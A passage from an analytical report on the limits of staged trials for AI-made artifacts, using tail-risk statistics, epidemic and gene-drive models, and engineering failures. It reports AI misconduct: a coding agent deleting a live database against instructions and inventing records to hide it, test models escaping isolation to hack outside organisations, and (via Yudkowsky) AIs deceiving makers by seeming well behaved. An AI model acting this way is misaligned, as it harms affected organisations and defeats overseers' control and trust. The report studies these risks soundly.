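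How much difference a cap makes depends on the tail index. With the figures in the LessWrong post, capping claims at $10 billion lowers the average month's claims only from $3 million to $2.98 million, still more than the insurer earns, because claims that large come once in a million months. This answers a reader who argued in the comments that the insurer would be profitable because it could never have to pay more than, say, $10 billion, even if every building it covers burned down. But if the tail index is below 1, the average depends mostly on the cap. At 0.7, a cap ten times as high roughly doubles the expected loss, so a careless guess at the cap leads to a bad estimate. Chen and Wang, whose review collects measured tail indices below 1 for several kinds of loss, defend models with an infinite mean partly for this reason. They accept that the money in the world is finite, but argue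 that these models often fit the data better and that imposing a limit can give varying or misleading results.

A cap on the loss also doesn't help much if it is very high. Suppose we can't rule out that an artifact kills everyone, so L is 8 billion deaths. Then 1,000 clean trials only put the expected loss below 24 million deaths per use. Lowering that limit to one death per use would take 24 billion clean trials.

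For most programs this limit is far too high. Nobody thinks a spreadsheet could kill 8 billion people, so L for a spreadsheet is much lower. We know this without any trials, from what spreadsheets can do and what they are connected to. An organism that can reproduce is harder, because we may not know enough about it to set L much below the maximum. The LessWrong poster wrote in the comments that most long-tail problems come from the number of different rare failures, each with bounded consequences, but made an exception for risks to human survival, where the size of a single event matters.

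### The shadow mean

The limit of 3L/n assumes that every failure costs as much as possible, which is far too pessimistic if most failures are small. Taleb and Cirillo proposed a way to combine a cap with what the records show about the tail. They call the result the shadow mean, because it is not directly visible in the data. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose the cap L from outside knowledge.
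2. Replace each recorded loss y by a new number, z = −L × ln(1 − y/L). (The full formula also has a lower bound, left out here.) If y is small compared with L, z is almost the same as y. As y approaches L, z goes to infinity.
3. Fit a power-law tail to the new numbers, which have no upper limit.
4. Convert the fitted tail back into losses below L, and calculate their average.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied this to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people, with the world population, 7.7 billion, as the cap. The conversion hardly changes the data: even an epidemic with 100 million deaths becomes only 100.7 million. About a third of the epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, and for these the fitted tail index was about 0.62, which without a cap would mean an infinite average. The recorded average for these large epidemics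 is 13.9 million deaths, and the shadow mean is 20.1 million. For all 72 epidemics, the recorded average is 4.9 million and the shadow mean is about 7 million.

Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objected that the formula for z is arbitrary. It determines how the probability falls off near the cap, where there are no data, and other formulas would fit the same records equally well. Corral tried several alternatives while keeping the tail index and the cap almost the same. The average death toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, with the highest figure coming from Cirillo and Taleb's own formula. Cutting the power law off at the cap gave 17.9 million. A direct calculation for this tail index also gives a lower average with a sharp cutoff than with Cirillo and Taleb's method, contrary to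 what they claimed in 2015. Their formula makes epidemics that kill nearly everyone too likely, which Corral called unphysical. Corral concluded that there is no point in calculating the average and that people should measure the risk another way.

Corral seems right that the data can't determine the tail's shape near the cap, and a tenfold range is too wide for most decisions. The shadow mean is still a useful reminder that the plain average leaves out everything worse than the worst event on record. But nobody can calculate the shadow mean for a new AI-made program that has passed all its trials, because there are no losses to fit a tail to. An analyst would have to estimate the tail from the failures of older technology and assume that the new program fails in similar ways.

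## How heavy are the tails of real technological losses?

Researchers have estimated the tail index for several kinds of loss from older technology. Many of the estimates are below 1, which would make the average loss infinite if nothing capped it. The estimates are rough because they depend on the largest losses, which are always few.

### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents in the nuclear power industry between 1946 and 2014. They put a dollar figure on each, covering property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for every death. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total.

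They fitted a power law to the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million and got a tail index of about 0.55. The estimate stays between 0.5 and 0.6 as the threshold rises from $20 million to $1 billion. It drops when the threshold is set below $20 million, which is typical of records that miss small events. If half of the small accidents go unreported, the large ones make up too large a share of the record, and the tail looks heavier than it is.

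Before 1980, nuclear accidents above $20 million had a median cost of $283 million and an exponential tail. Afterwards the median fell to $77 million and there were fewer accidents per reactor, but the tail was much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also think operators may have started to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without improving safety. An earlier analysis, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), split the accidents from 1957 to 2011 into five periods of 25 accidents each and found the same kind of tail in every period, so the change in the tail around 1980 is open to doubt.

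The 2012 analysis also compared the accident record with the industry's own safety analysis, using a model in which an accident spreads in steps. To match the safety analysis, each step had to increase the damage by 5 percent and have a 90 percent chance of leading to another. Those values imply a tail index of ln(1/0.9)/ln(1.05), or about 2.2, and therefore a finite average damage. The index estimated from actual accidents was 1 or less.

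Even a tail index of 0.55 may be too high for the worst accidents. Four radiation releases, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were larger than we would expect from the smaller ones. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings", meaning extremes that do not belong to the same distribution as the rest. The evidence is weaker for dollar losses, where the five largest accidents give an index of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.19.

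### Data breaches and cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the identities lost in each data breach. Their data covered 956 incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2008, according to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021). The tail index was 0.7 ± 0.1 and did not vary with the type or size of organisation. The largest possible breach grew faster than the organisation, so an organisation ten times as big could lose about 20 times as many identities. For financial losses from cyber incidents, Chen and Wang cite two studies by Martin Eling and co-authors, from 2019 and 2020, that found indices of 0.6 to 0.7.

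Insurers worry most about incidents that hit many organisations at once. Only six in the past decade caused losses above $800 million, which is too few for fitting a tail. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues therefore added smaller incidents of the same kind in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026). They had a language model read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause, which produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the labels by hand and found four mistakes.

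The claims did not show the full economic losses, because insurers record only the insured part and many claims were still open. Henderson and colleagues instead ranked the events by number of victims and found that a power law was plausible. An event ten times as large was five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.7 and 0.85. They expect an event 100 times as large as the largest in those five years about once every 206 years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion.

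The tail index for dollars can differ from the tail index for victims. If the loss grows as the number of victims to the power k, the dollar index is the victim index divided by k. A victim index of 0.8 then gives a dollar index of 0.67 if k is 1.2, or 1 if k is 0.8. The dollar forecast is even less certain. It implies that the largest event in the data cost between $1 billion and $2.5 billion, but the data include the CrowdStrike outage, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the outage cost tens of billions of dollars in the United States alone.

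### Cost overruns in IT projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared the final cost of 4,677 projects with the original estimate. The median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times the estimate and the worst 280 times. For projects that cost more than double the estimate, the tail index was 1.3. (The paper gives 2.3, because it uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher.)

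That figure depends strongly on where the tail is taken to begin. The index is 2.2 when fitted to every project that went over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues set the threshold at double the estimate because the power law fit the data best there. For thresholds between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, the index falls below 1, so the same data can imply a finite or an infinite average. The choice also affects ordinary forecasts. With an index of 2.2, one in 160 projects beyond the threshold exceeds ten times that threshold, compared with one in 20 if the index is 1.3.

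The sample probably leaves out some of the worst projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data and only 29 agreed, though some of those supplied data on projects for many clients. US government agencies provided about half the sample. The data also exclude projects cancelled before completion. Missing large losses make a tail look lighter than it is, the opposite of the effect of missing small ones.

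A heavy tail in these ratios also doesn't imply a heavy tail in dollar amounts. The project that cost 280 times its estimate was a workflow customisation budgeted at $1,500. It ended up costing $425,000, which most large companies could easily absorb.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the tail comes from connections between the parts of an IT system, because a problem in one part can set off problems in others. They showed in a simulation that such chain reactions can produce large overruns. If they are right, an AI-made program that connects to many other systems may have a heavier tail than one that runs on its own.

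### Epidemic deaths and the lognormal

Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index of 0.62 for epidemics from only the 25 events with more than 200,000 deaths. They estimated the inverse of the index as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either way give an index from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the estimate does not rule out a finite average.

The shortage of large events is a general problem. For a pure power law, the standard error of the tail index α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses in the tail. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an index of 0.9 is below 1 requires about 300 such losses. Chen and Wang cite a study of banks' operational losses, from causes such as fraud and system failures, in eight lines of business. Six of the eight estimated indices were below 1, but only two significantly so.

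Even a precise index is misleading if the tail isn't a power law. The most common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It often arises when many random factors multiply. Its tail is heavy in this report's sense but eventually falls faster than any power law, and the distribution always has a finite average.

A power law and a lognormal can look the same over the range of the data. Suppose 18 percent of losses exceed $10 million and 3.3 percent exceed $100 million. A power law with an index of 0.74 fits both figures, and so does a lognormal with a median of $1 million. But the probability of a loss above $10 billion is about one in 900 under the power law and one in 8,700 under the lognormal. Only a long record would be likely to contain such a loss.

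For IT projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted clearly better than a lognormal, although an earlier study of 106 software projects at one company had concluded that delays were lognormal. For epidemics, the choice is disputed. Corral reanalysed the same data in a short reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), and found that they may be compatible with a power-law tail but do not establish one. Corral then argued in a longer paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), that a lognormal explains the data equally well and that the estimated index changes with the threshold.

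Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly changing each death toll by up to 20 percent, 10,000 times, and by leaving out some epidemics. The estimate still implied an infinite average death toll. Corral objected that resampling an incomplete list can't make up for the epidemics missing from it.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) defended the estimate against another critic, John Ioannidis. He and his colleagues had argued that the list of epidemics suffered from selection bias because it left out tens of millions of outbreaks that must have killed only a couple of people each. Taleb and colleagues replied that a study of extremes is supposed to select extremes, and that the list probably includes most epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. They also drew nine random sets of 30 epidemics from the 72, and the tail index stayed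 about the same.

This seems a good answer to Ioannidis, because small outbreaks don't affect a tail that starts at 200,000 deaths. It doesn't answer Corral, because random subsets of lognormal data would also give indices similar to one another, and no subset can include an epidemic that nobody recorded. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) uses models with an infinite average, but concedes that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real data set, even where it fits best.

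### Comparing the estimates

| What the study measured | Source | Data | Tail index | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from nuclear accidents | Wheatley and colleagues | 59 accidents after 1980 | 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.6, depending on the threshold |
| Identities lost per data breach | Maillart and Sornette | 956 incidents | 0.7 | ± 0.1 |
| Financial losses from cyber incidents | Eling and co-authors, cited by Chen and Wang | Two studies | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang give only the range |
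| Victims of shared cyber incidents | Henderson and colleagues | More than 150 events | 0.7 to 0.85 | Dollar losses may have a different index |
| Final cost of IT projects divided by estimate | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 projects, 495 of them in the tail | 1.3 | Standard deviation 0.2, but from 2.2 to below 1 depending on the threshold |
| Deaths in epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics, 25 of them in the tail | 0.62 | About 0.4 to 1.7 |

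These subjects are not a fair sample of technology, because researchers study the tails of nuclear accidents and epidemics partly for the disasters both have produced, and nobody publishes tail indices for ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. Still, cyber losses and IT projects are the closest comparisons we have for AI-made programs, and their tail indices range from about 0.6 to 1.3. At 1.3, the largest 1 in 1,000 failures would account for about 20 percent of the expected loss. A company that deploys an AI-made program across many connected systems should therefore not assume that its losses will have a light tail without a specific reason to think so.

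### What is known about losses from AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight), and co-authors from other insurers, universities and AI companies. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years.

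The fall may be partly due to better models and partly to users learning where AI works. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. The index also combines very different kinds of incident, including deliberate misuse.

Trout and colleagues believe that the worst losses are growing at the same time. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, which the airline had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

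These cases are weak evidence that the tail itself is getting heavier, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the tail doesn't change. If incidents quadruple and the tail index stays at 0.7, the largest loss will typically be about seven times as large. The rise from an airline refund to tens of millions is much steeper than that, but Trout and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, and the larger sums come from lawsuits. Their explanation, that one mistake can do more harm because people are giving AI more consequential work, is still plausible. Fewer failures per use combined with larger worst losses would resemble what Wheatley and colleagues found for nuclear power after 1980.

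Nobody seems to have published a severity distribution for AI-made artifacts. Trout and colleagues say only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed", and they want insurers to build a shared database of incidents. Insurers may have better figures in their private claims files. Even a good database of AI incidents might not be enough, because it would have to distinguish harm caused by artifacts from other harm. In one of the paper's examples, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after someone had told it to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. The agent did this itself, but if a program it wrote had deleted the database months later, the people reporting the incident might not even have mentioned that an AI wrote the program.

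### How insurers treat the tail

Insurers have mostly covered AI losses without planning to. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent coverage", under policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, such as those for cyber attacks and professional mistakes. Many insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140 percent more than in 2024.

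Trout and colleagues consider these exclusions prudent but want insurers to sell explicit AI cover as well. They advise that this cover exclude, at least for now, losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurance normally relies on losses happening independently, so that premiums from all customers can pay the claims of the few who have a loss. If one loss can be larger than all the others combined, selling more policies can increase the risk of catastrophe faster than it increases premiums.

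Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion and that the COVID-19 pandemic cost it about $20 trillion. To cover losses of that size, they suggest a mutual insurer owned jointly by AI developers, government guarantees, and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens.

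## How does the worst outcome change with the size of the trial?

A company that can't insure against a very large loss can still try to keep the loss small by deploying to only a few users. Whether this works depends on how the loss grows with the share of users who have the artifact. Here f is that share, and L is the worst loss at full deployment.

| Kind of harm | Worst loss from a trial | What a clean trial leaves open |
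|---|---|---|
| Additive: each user's loss is separate | f × L | Failures too rare to show up |
| Self-propagating: the harm spreads by itself | Close to L, however small f is | Whether the next release will spread |
| Threshold: the harm starts only above a certain scale | Nothing, if the trial stays below that scale | Everything above that scale |
| Delayed: the harm appears after the watching time | f × L, but too late to end the trial | Everything after the watching time |

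### Additive harm

The harm from the CrowdStrike fault was additive, since each machine crashed on its own. Trial and revert suits this kind of harm if the worst outcome of the smallest possible trial is acceptable. Even a trial of one use can lose $1 billion if the program can lose that much in a single use.

The share of users is only one measure of a trial's size. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that modify themselves, puts every change through a canary stage. It lists other limits for that stage, including which tools the agent can use, how often it can use them, what data it can reach, how long it runs and how much it can spend. Sending only a small share of requests to the agent may be enough if it just reads and summarises documents, but an agent that can delete a database needs the other limits too, because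 one request could do all the damage.

### Staged rollout and irreversible operations

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, give a formula for how far a staged rollout reduces damage that nobody can undo. They consider a large fleet of AI agents, of which a share g depends on something that can fail for all of them at once, such as a bad model update. The probability of such a shared failure is p. If it happens, each dependent agent carries out an irreversible, destructive operation with probability φ. At other times, and for the rest of the fleet, the probability is only φ₀. Each operation does damage θ. If p is at most 5 percent and nothing prevents the operations, the average damage per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases is

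θφ₀ + θ × g × (φ − φ₀) × p/0.05

In their example, θ is 1, p is 3 percent, φ is 50 percent and φ₀ is 1 percent. If the whole fleet depends on the new update, the formula gives 0.304. If a staged rollout has given the update to only 1 percent of the agents, the result is 0.013. Staged rollout therefore works well against the shared failure, although the background rate of 0.01 remains.

Neither rollback nor review appears in the formula. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only two measures can reduce irreversible damage: making the operation impossible for the agents and reducing the share of agents exposed to the shared failure.

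For rollback, this is true almost by definition. The claim about review is more substantial, and it follows from assuming that review happens only after the operation. The simulation in which review has no effect also assumes this, so it doesn't test the assumption. In an earlier simulation in the same paper, reviewers look at the riskiest actions first and block nine in ten of the harmful ones they look at. Review then reduces irreversible catastrophes, but never below about 66 per 100,000 sessions, which would be about 660 a year at a million sessions a year. So a person who checks deletions beforehand can help a great deal, but may not help enough if each deletion is ruinous.

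These numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the probability of a shared failure is very hard to estimate, because a fleet may have had only one such failure in its history, or none. The formula also treats each agent's damage as separate, so it covers only additive harm.

### A branching process

Suppose each case of some harm, such as an infected computer or animal, causes m new cases on average. Suppose also that the number of new cases follows a Poisson distribution, which is what we get if each case has many independent chances to spread, each with a small probability.

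If m is below 1, the expected total from one release is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m). At m = 0.9 the harm dies out after 10 cases on average. If m is above 1 that sum is infinite, but a single release can still die out by luck. Let s be the chance that it takes off instead. The number of new cases that go on to start a lasting outbreak of their own has a Poisson distribution with mean ms, and the release dies out if there are none, which has probability e^(−ms). So

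s = 1 − e^(−ms)

With a Poisson distribution, the chance that a release takes off is about 18 percent for m = 1.1 and about 80 percent for m = 2. More releases die out if spread is more uneven, with a few cases causing most of the new ones. With a geometric distribution, the chance of taking off is 9 percent for m = 1.1 and 50 percent for m = 2.

A smaller trial makes an outbreak less likely. At m = 1.1, a single release has an 18 percent chance of starting one, compared with 86 percent for ten separate releases. But an outbreak that takes off grows just as large in either case, unless somebody stops it. Stopping it is easier when m is this close to 1, because the number of new cases takes about seven rounds of spread to double.

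Releases that die out also provide very little evidence about m. When m is 1.1, the releases that die out follow exactly the same pattern as releases with an m of 0.91, so we can't distinguish the two even by carefully counting cases. The only evidence is that the releases died out, and it is weak. Ruling out an m of 1.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 16 releases that all die out. If m is 1.1, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of those 16 releases starts an outbreak that doesn't die out.

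Branching also produces heavy tails. At m = 1 every outbreak eventually dies out, but the total number of cases has a power-law tail with an index of 0.5, so its average is infinite. About one release in 125 leads to more than 10,000 cases.

Nagaraj and Lee use the same mathematics for AI agents that expose one another to a fault. If a share g is exposed at the start, the final share x solves

x = 1 − (1 − g) × e^(−mx)

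If a staged rollout initially exposes one in 1,000 agents in a large fleet, about 1 percent of agents end up exposed when m is 0.9, 18 percent when m is 1.1, and 80 percent when m is 2. Halving the rollout roughly halves the damage from a shared failure when m is below 1, but makes almost no difference when m is above 1.

A trial can also underestimate m if it measures only one route. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised agent passes on a technical fault to 0.8 others on average and persuades another 0.4 to take the same harmful action. An outbreak would die out if it spread by either route alone. Together the routes give an m of 1.2, and an outbreak reaches 31 percent of the fleet. This assumes that an agent persuaded to act can also pass on the technical fault. If it can only persuade others, the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think persuaded agents can usually pass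 on the fault when agents share a workspace, but they have no measurements. Their network is also random, and they accept that the exact threshold would be different in a real one.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that parents pass on to more than the usual half of their offspring. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it makes the animals that carry it slightly less fit.

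*Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) simulated small releases of drives meant to alter a population rather than shrink it, assuming that the drive cut an animal's reproductive rate by 10 percent. As in a branching process, the drive either soon disappeared or spread to roughly the level it reached after a much larger release. Releasing ten animals made that spread nearly certain. In a version with five separate populations, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to reach another population even with only one migrant every two generations.

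In 2016 the US National Academies recommended field trials of gene drives. Esvelt and Gemmell wrote in *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (2017) that a safe field trial was "likely to be an oxymoron". Esvelt had suggested using gene drives for conservation in an early paper, but by 2017 he considered that a mistake. Noble and colleagues later warned that even a contained field trial could lead to unintended spread.

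Their main example was New Zealand, which wants to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. A drive that made rats infertile would probably take several years to clear the country, and in that time a few rats could reach other countries by ship. People might also move them on purpose. Somebody once smuggled a rabbit virus into New Zealand, where rabbits were causing up to $50 million of damage a year. Rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year, so the temptation to smuggle in rats carrying the drive would be far greater.

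Withdrawing a gene drive would be difficult as well. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to remove the harmful part of the first. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that the second drive would replace the population again rather than restore the original one, and would leave synthetic genes in the wild.

All of this evidence comes from models. When Noble and colleagues varied their assumptions, some changes made invasion less likely. For mosquitoes, which lay many eggs at once, it would take about seven to match the effect of one animal in the basic model. Resistance to the drive helped only if it was common. More than half of the animals had to be resistant from the start to keep the drive's average peak below 10 percent. The results don't carry over directly to drives that suppress a population, like the one for rats, because these might wipe out the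 local animals before any left.

A self-propagating drive can spread as far from a field trial as from a full release, but how bad that is depends on what the drive does. Noble and colleagues expected most laboratory drives to be temporary and to cause no ecological change. They worried more that an unauthorised release would turn the public against gene drives, which could delay their use against malaria and lead to many deaths. Esvelt and Gemmell conceded that Eurasia might do quite well without black and brown rats. Both groups consider malaria a suitable use, because the aim is to reach every population of the mosquito. Researchers are also working on drives that stop after a number of generations. Mirror bacteria, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules, raise the same problem of spread with much higher stakes.

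*The Precautionary Principle* (2014) argues that evidence from experience comes too late for harm of this kind, and that people should ask beforehand whether it could spread. It claims that they can answer this reliably from how a system is connected, without knowing what the harm will be. That seems right for gene drives, which are designed to spread. The question is harder to answer when nobody knows that the connection exists.

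### Harm that appears only at scale or after a delay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants around 1930, replacing gases that were poisonous or flammable. Early tests correctly showed that CFCs were neither. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply each spring, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production.

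No small trial would have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer. If one city had used CFC refrigerators for ten years while everybody else waited, the trial would have been safe because the damage would have been far smaller than the ozone layer's natural variation, but for the same reason nobody would have thought to measure it. The first warning came from chemistry, when CFCs were already in use worldwide. Withdrawing them was also slow to help, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. Still, the harm grew slowly enough for governments to act before it became much worse.

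In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a threshold harm appeared within minutes. A mutual fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, fast automated traders began passing the contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones share index was down by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, at its lowest, and then regained most of that within half an hour.

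A trial with 75 contracts would have gone smoothly, because sales that small hardly affect the market. Even a sale of the full size might have gone smoothly on a calmer day, since investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon. The same company had sold as many contracts before without a crash, but that sale took more than five hours and was partly done by hand. How much of the crash the program caused is disputed, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to it through fake orders. The damage was at least partly reversible, since a five-second trading pause helped stop the fall in futures and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

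*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, proposes a rule that fits these cases. It ranks tests on a ladder whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are testing on old data, testing on isolated copies, watching live systems without changing them, and a narrow canary deployment. A claim about a system "may never be promoted above the highest rung actually evaluated". By the same reasoning, a trial on 1 percent of users supports claims about deployments of about that size, and each expansion is a new trial.

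Expanding in steps works for a threshold harm that appears at once. A company that doubles the number of users at each step never goes beyond twice the largest scale it has found safe. This limit doesn't hold if the harm is delayed. Suppose a company starts with one user in 1,000 and doubles the number every week. If the harm takes two weeks to appear, four times as many people have the artifact by the time the first users are hurt. If the harm takes ten weeks to appear, everyone has the artifact by then.

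### Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

AI developers usually test a new system in an isolated environment before outsiders can use it. If the isolation holds, the worst loss to outsiders is zero, but in 2026 the isolation failed at two leading developers.

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The board combined what OpenAI may have thought were many small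 tests into one large test.

Monitoring also failed, and a stopping rule is useless if nobody notices the event that should trigger it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had first appeared more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

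Most of what is known about those earlier weeks comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the tests as misconfigured, so the isolation people were relying on was incomplete. One of the models, Mythos 5, created a malicious software package that ran on only 15 systems. But once a package is public, the number of systems it runs on depends on who installs it, however small the test was meant to be.

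The UK's AI Security Institute simulated the outside targets too. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the targets were simulated, the institute could count these attacks without anyone being harmed. The figures don't show how often the released version would do the same with its filters on. A simulation also has to be isolated from real systems, and the people running it need to check that isolation before they rely on it.

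## When must an AI-made artifact be right the first time?

Trial and revert works only if people can try again after a failure. A critical try is an action that would cause an unrecoverable failure if an assumption behind it were false. Yudkowsky believes that the first use of a sufficiently capable AI will be a critical try, and that safer trials beforehand won't teach people enough to get it right. He is writing mainly about AI systems, but much of his argument also applies to the artifacts they make.

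### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that safe experiments are useless. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI hosts on its website, he accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. His argument is about the step from those systems to one that could kill everyone:

1. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone.
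2. Nobody can correct such an AI by letting it kill people and then training it not to. Its makers have to train and test at a level where they would survive a failure.
3. Whatever made the AI behave well at the safe level must still work at the dangerous level, where the AI has options it didn't have before.
4. If it doesn't work there, nobody will be left to fix it.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that step 3 will succeed. A problem may first appear at the higher level, or return there after a patch suppressed it at a lower one. His main example is an AI that deceives its makers by appearing better behaved than it is, which only a fairly capable AI could do. If we know nothing about the order in which problems appear, we might guess that this one comes about halfway, in which case about half of all problems would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive people.

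Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but researchers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the right form and find a solution that still works on the real problem. Some problems may have no safe version. For example, an AI may not see a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers until it is already dangerous. Researchers also don't get a thousand failed attempts at a task that changes the whole world.

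Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for certainty. He also thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The guess that deception comes halfway is the weakest part of the argument, since it rests only on not knowing the order.

### Two space probes

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, returned to the argument with examples from engineering. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992. Engineers lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months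 in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but a vacuum chamber on Earth can't reproduce such a long leak in zero gravity.

The other probe, Viking 1, had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and engineers never regained contact. This is the more worrying case for trial and revert because the failure destroyed the means of reverting, whereas CrowdStrike's customers could still reach their crashed machines in person.

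Yudkowsky argues that a safe test of an AI differs from the dangerous case partly because it is safe. An AI that can't kill everyone will, if it reasons correctly, conclude that it can't, so the test doesn't show what it would do if it could. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because a clever thief would pay back the ten.

Both probes are failures that Yudkowsky picked, so they don't show how often tests mislead engineers. Viking 1 did land on Mars at its first attempt. In a comment on the essay, Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, gave failure rates for cubesats, very small satellites made from standard parts. Until about 2009, around half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The figure later fell to about 20 percent. Wagner thinks it fell mostly because some companies launched many copies of one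 design, and other builders could buy parts that had already flown. If so, builders learned a good deal from flights that they hadn't learned on the ground.

### What makes a try critical

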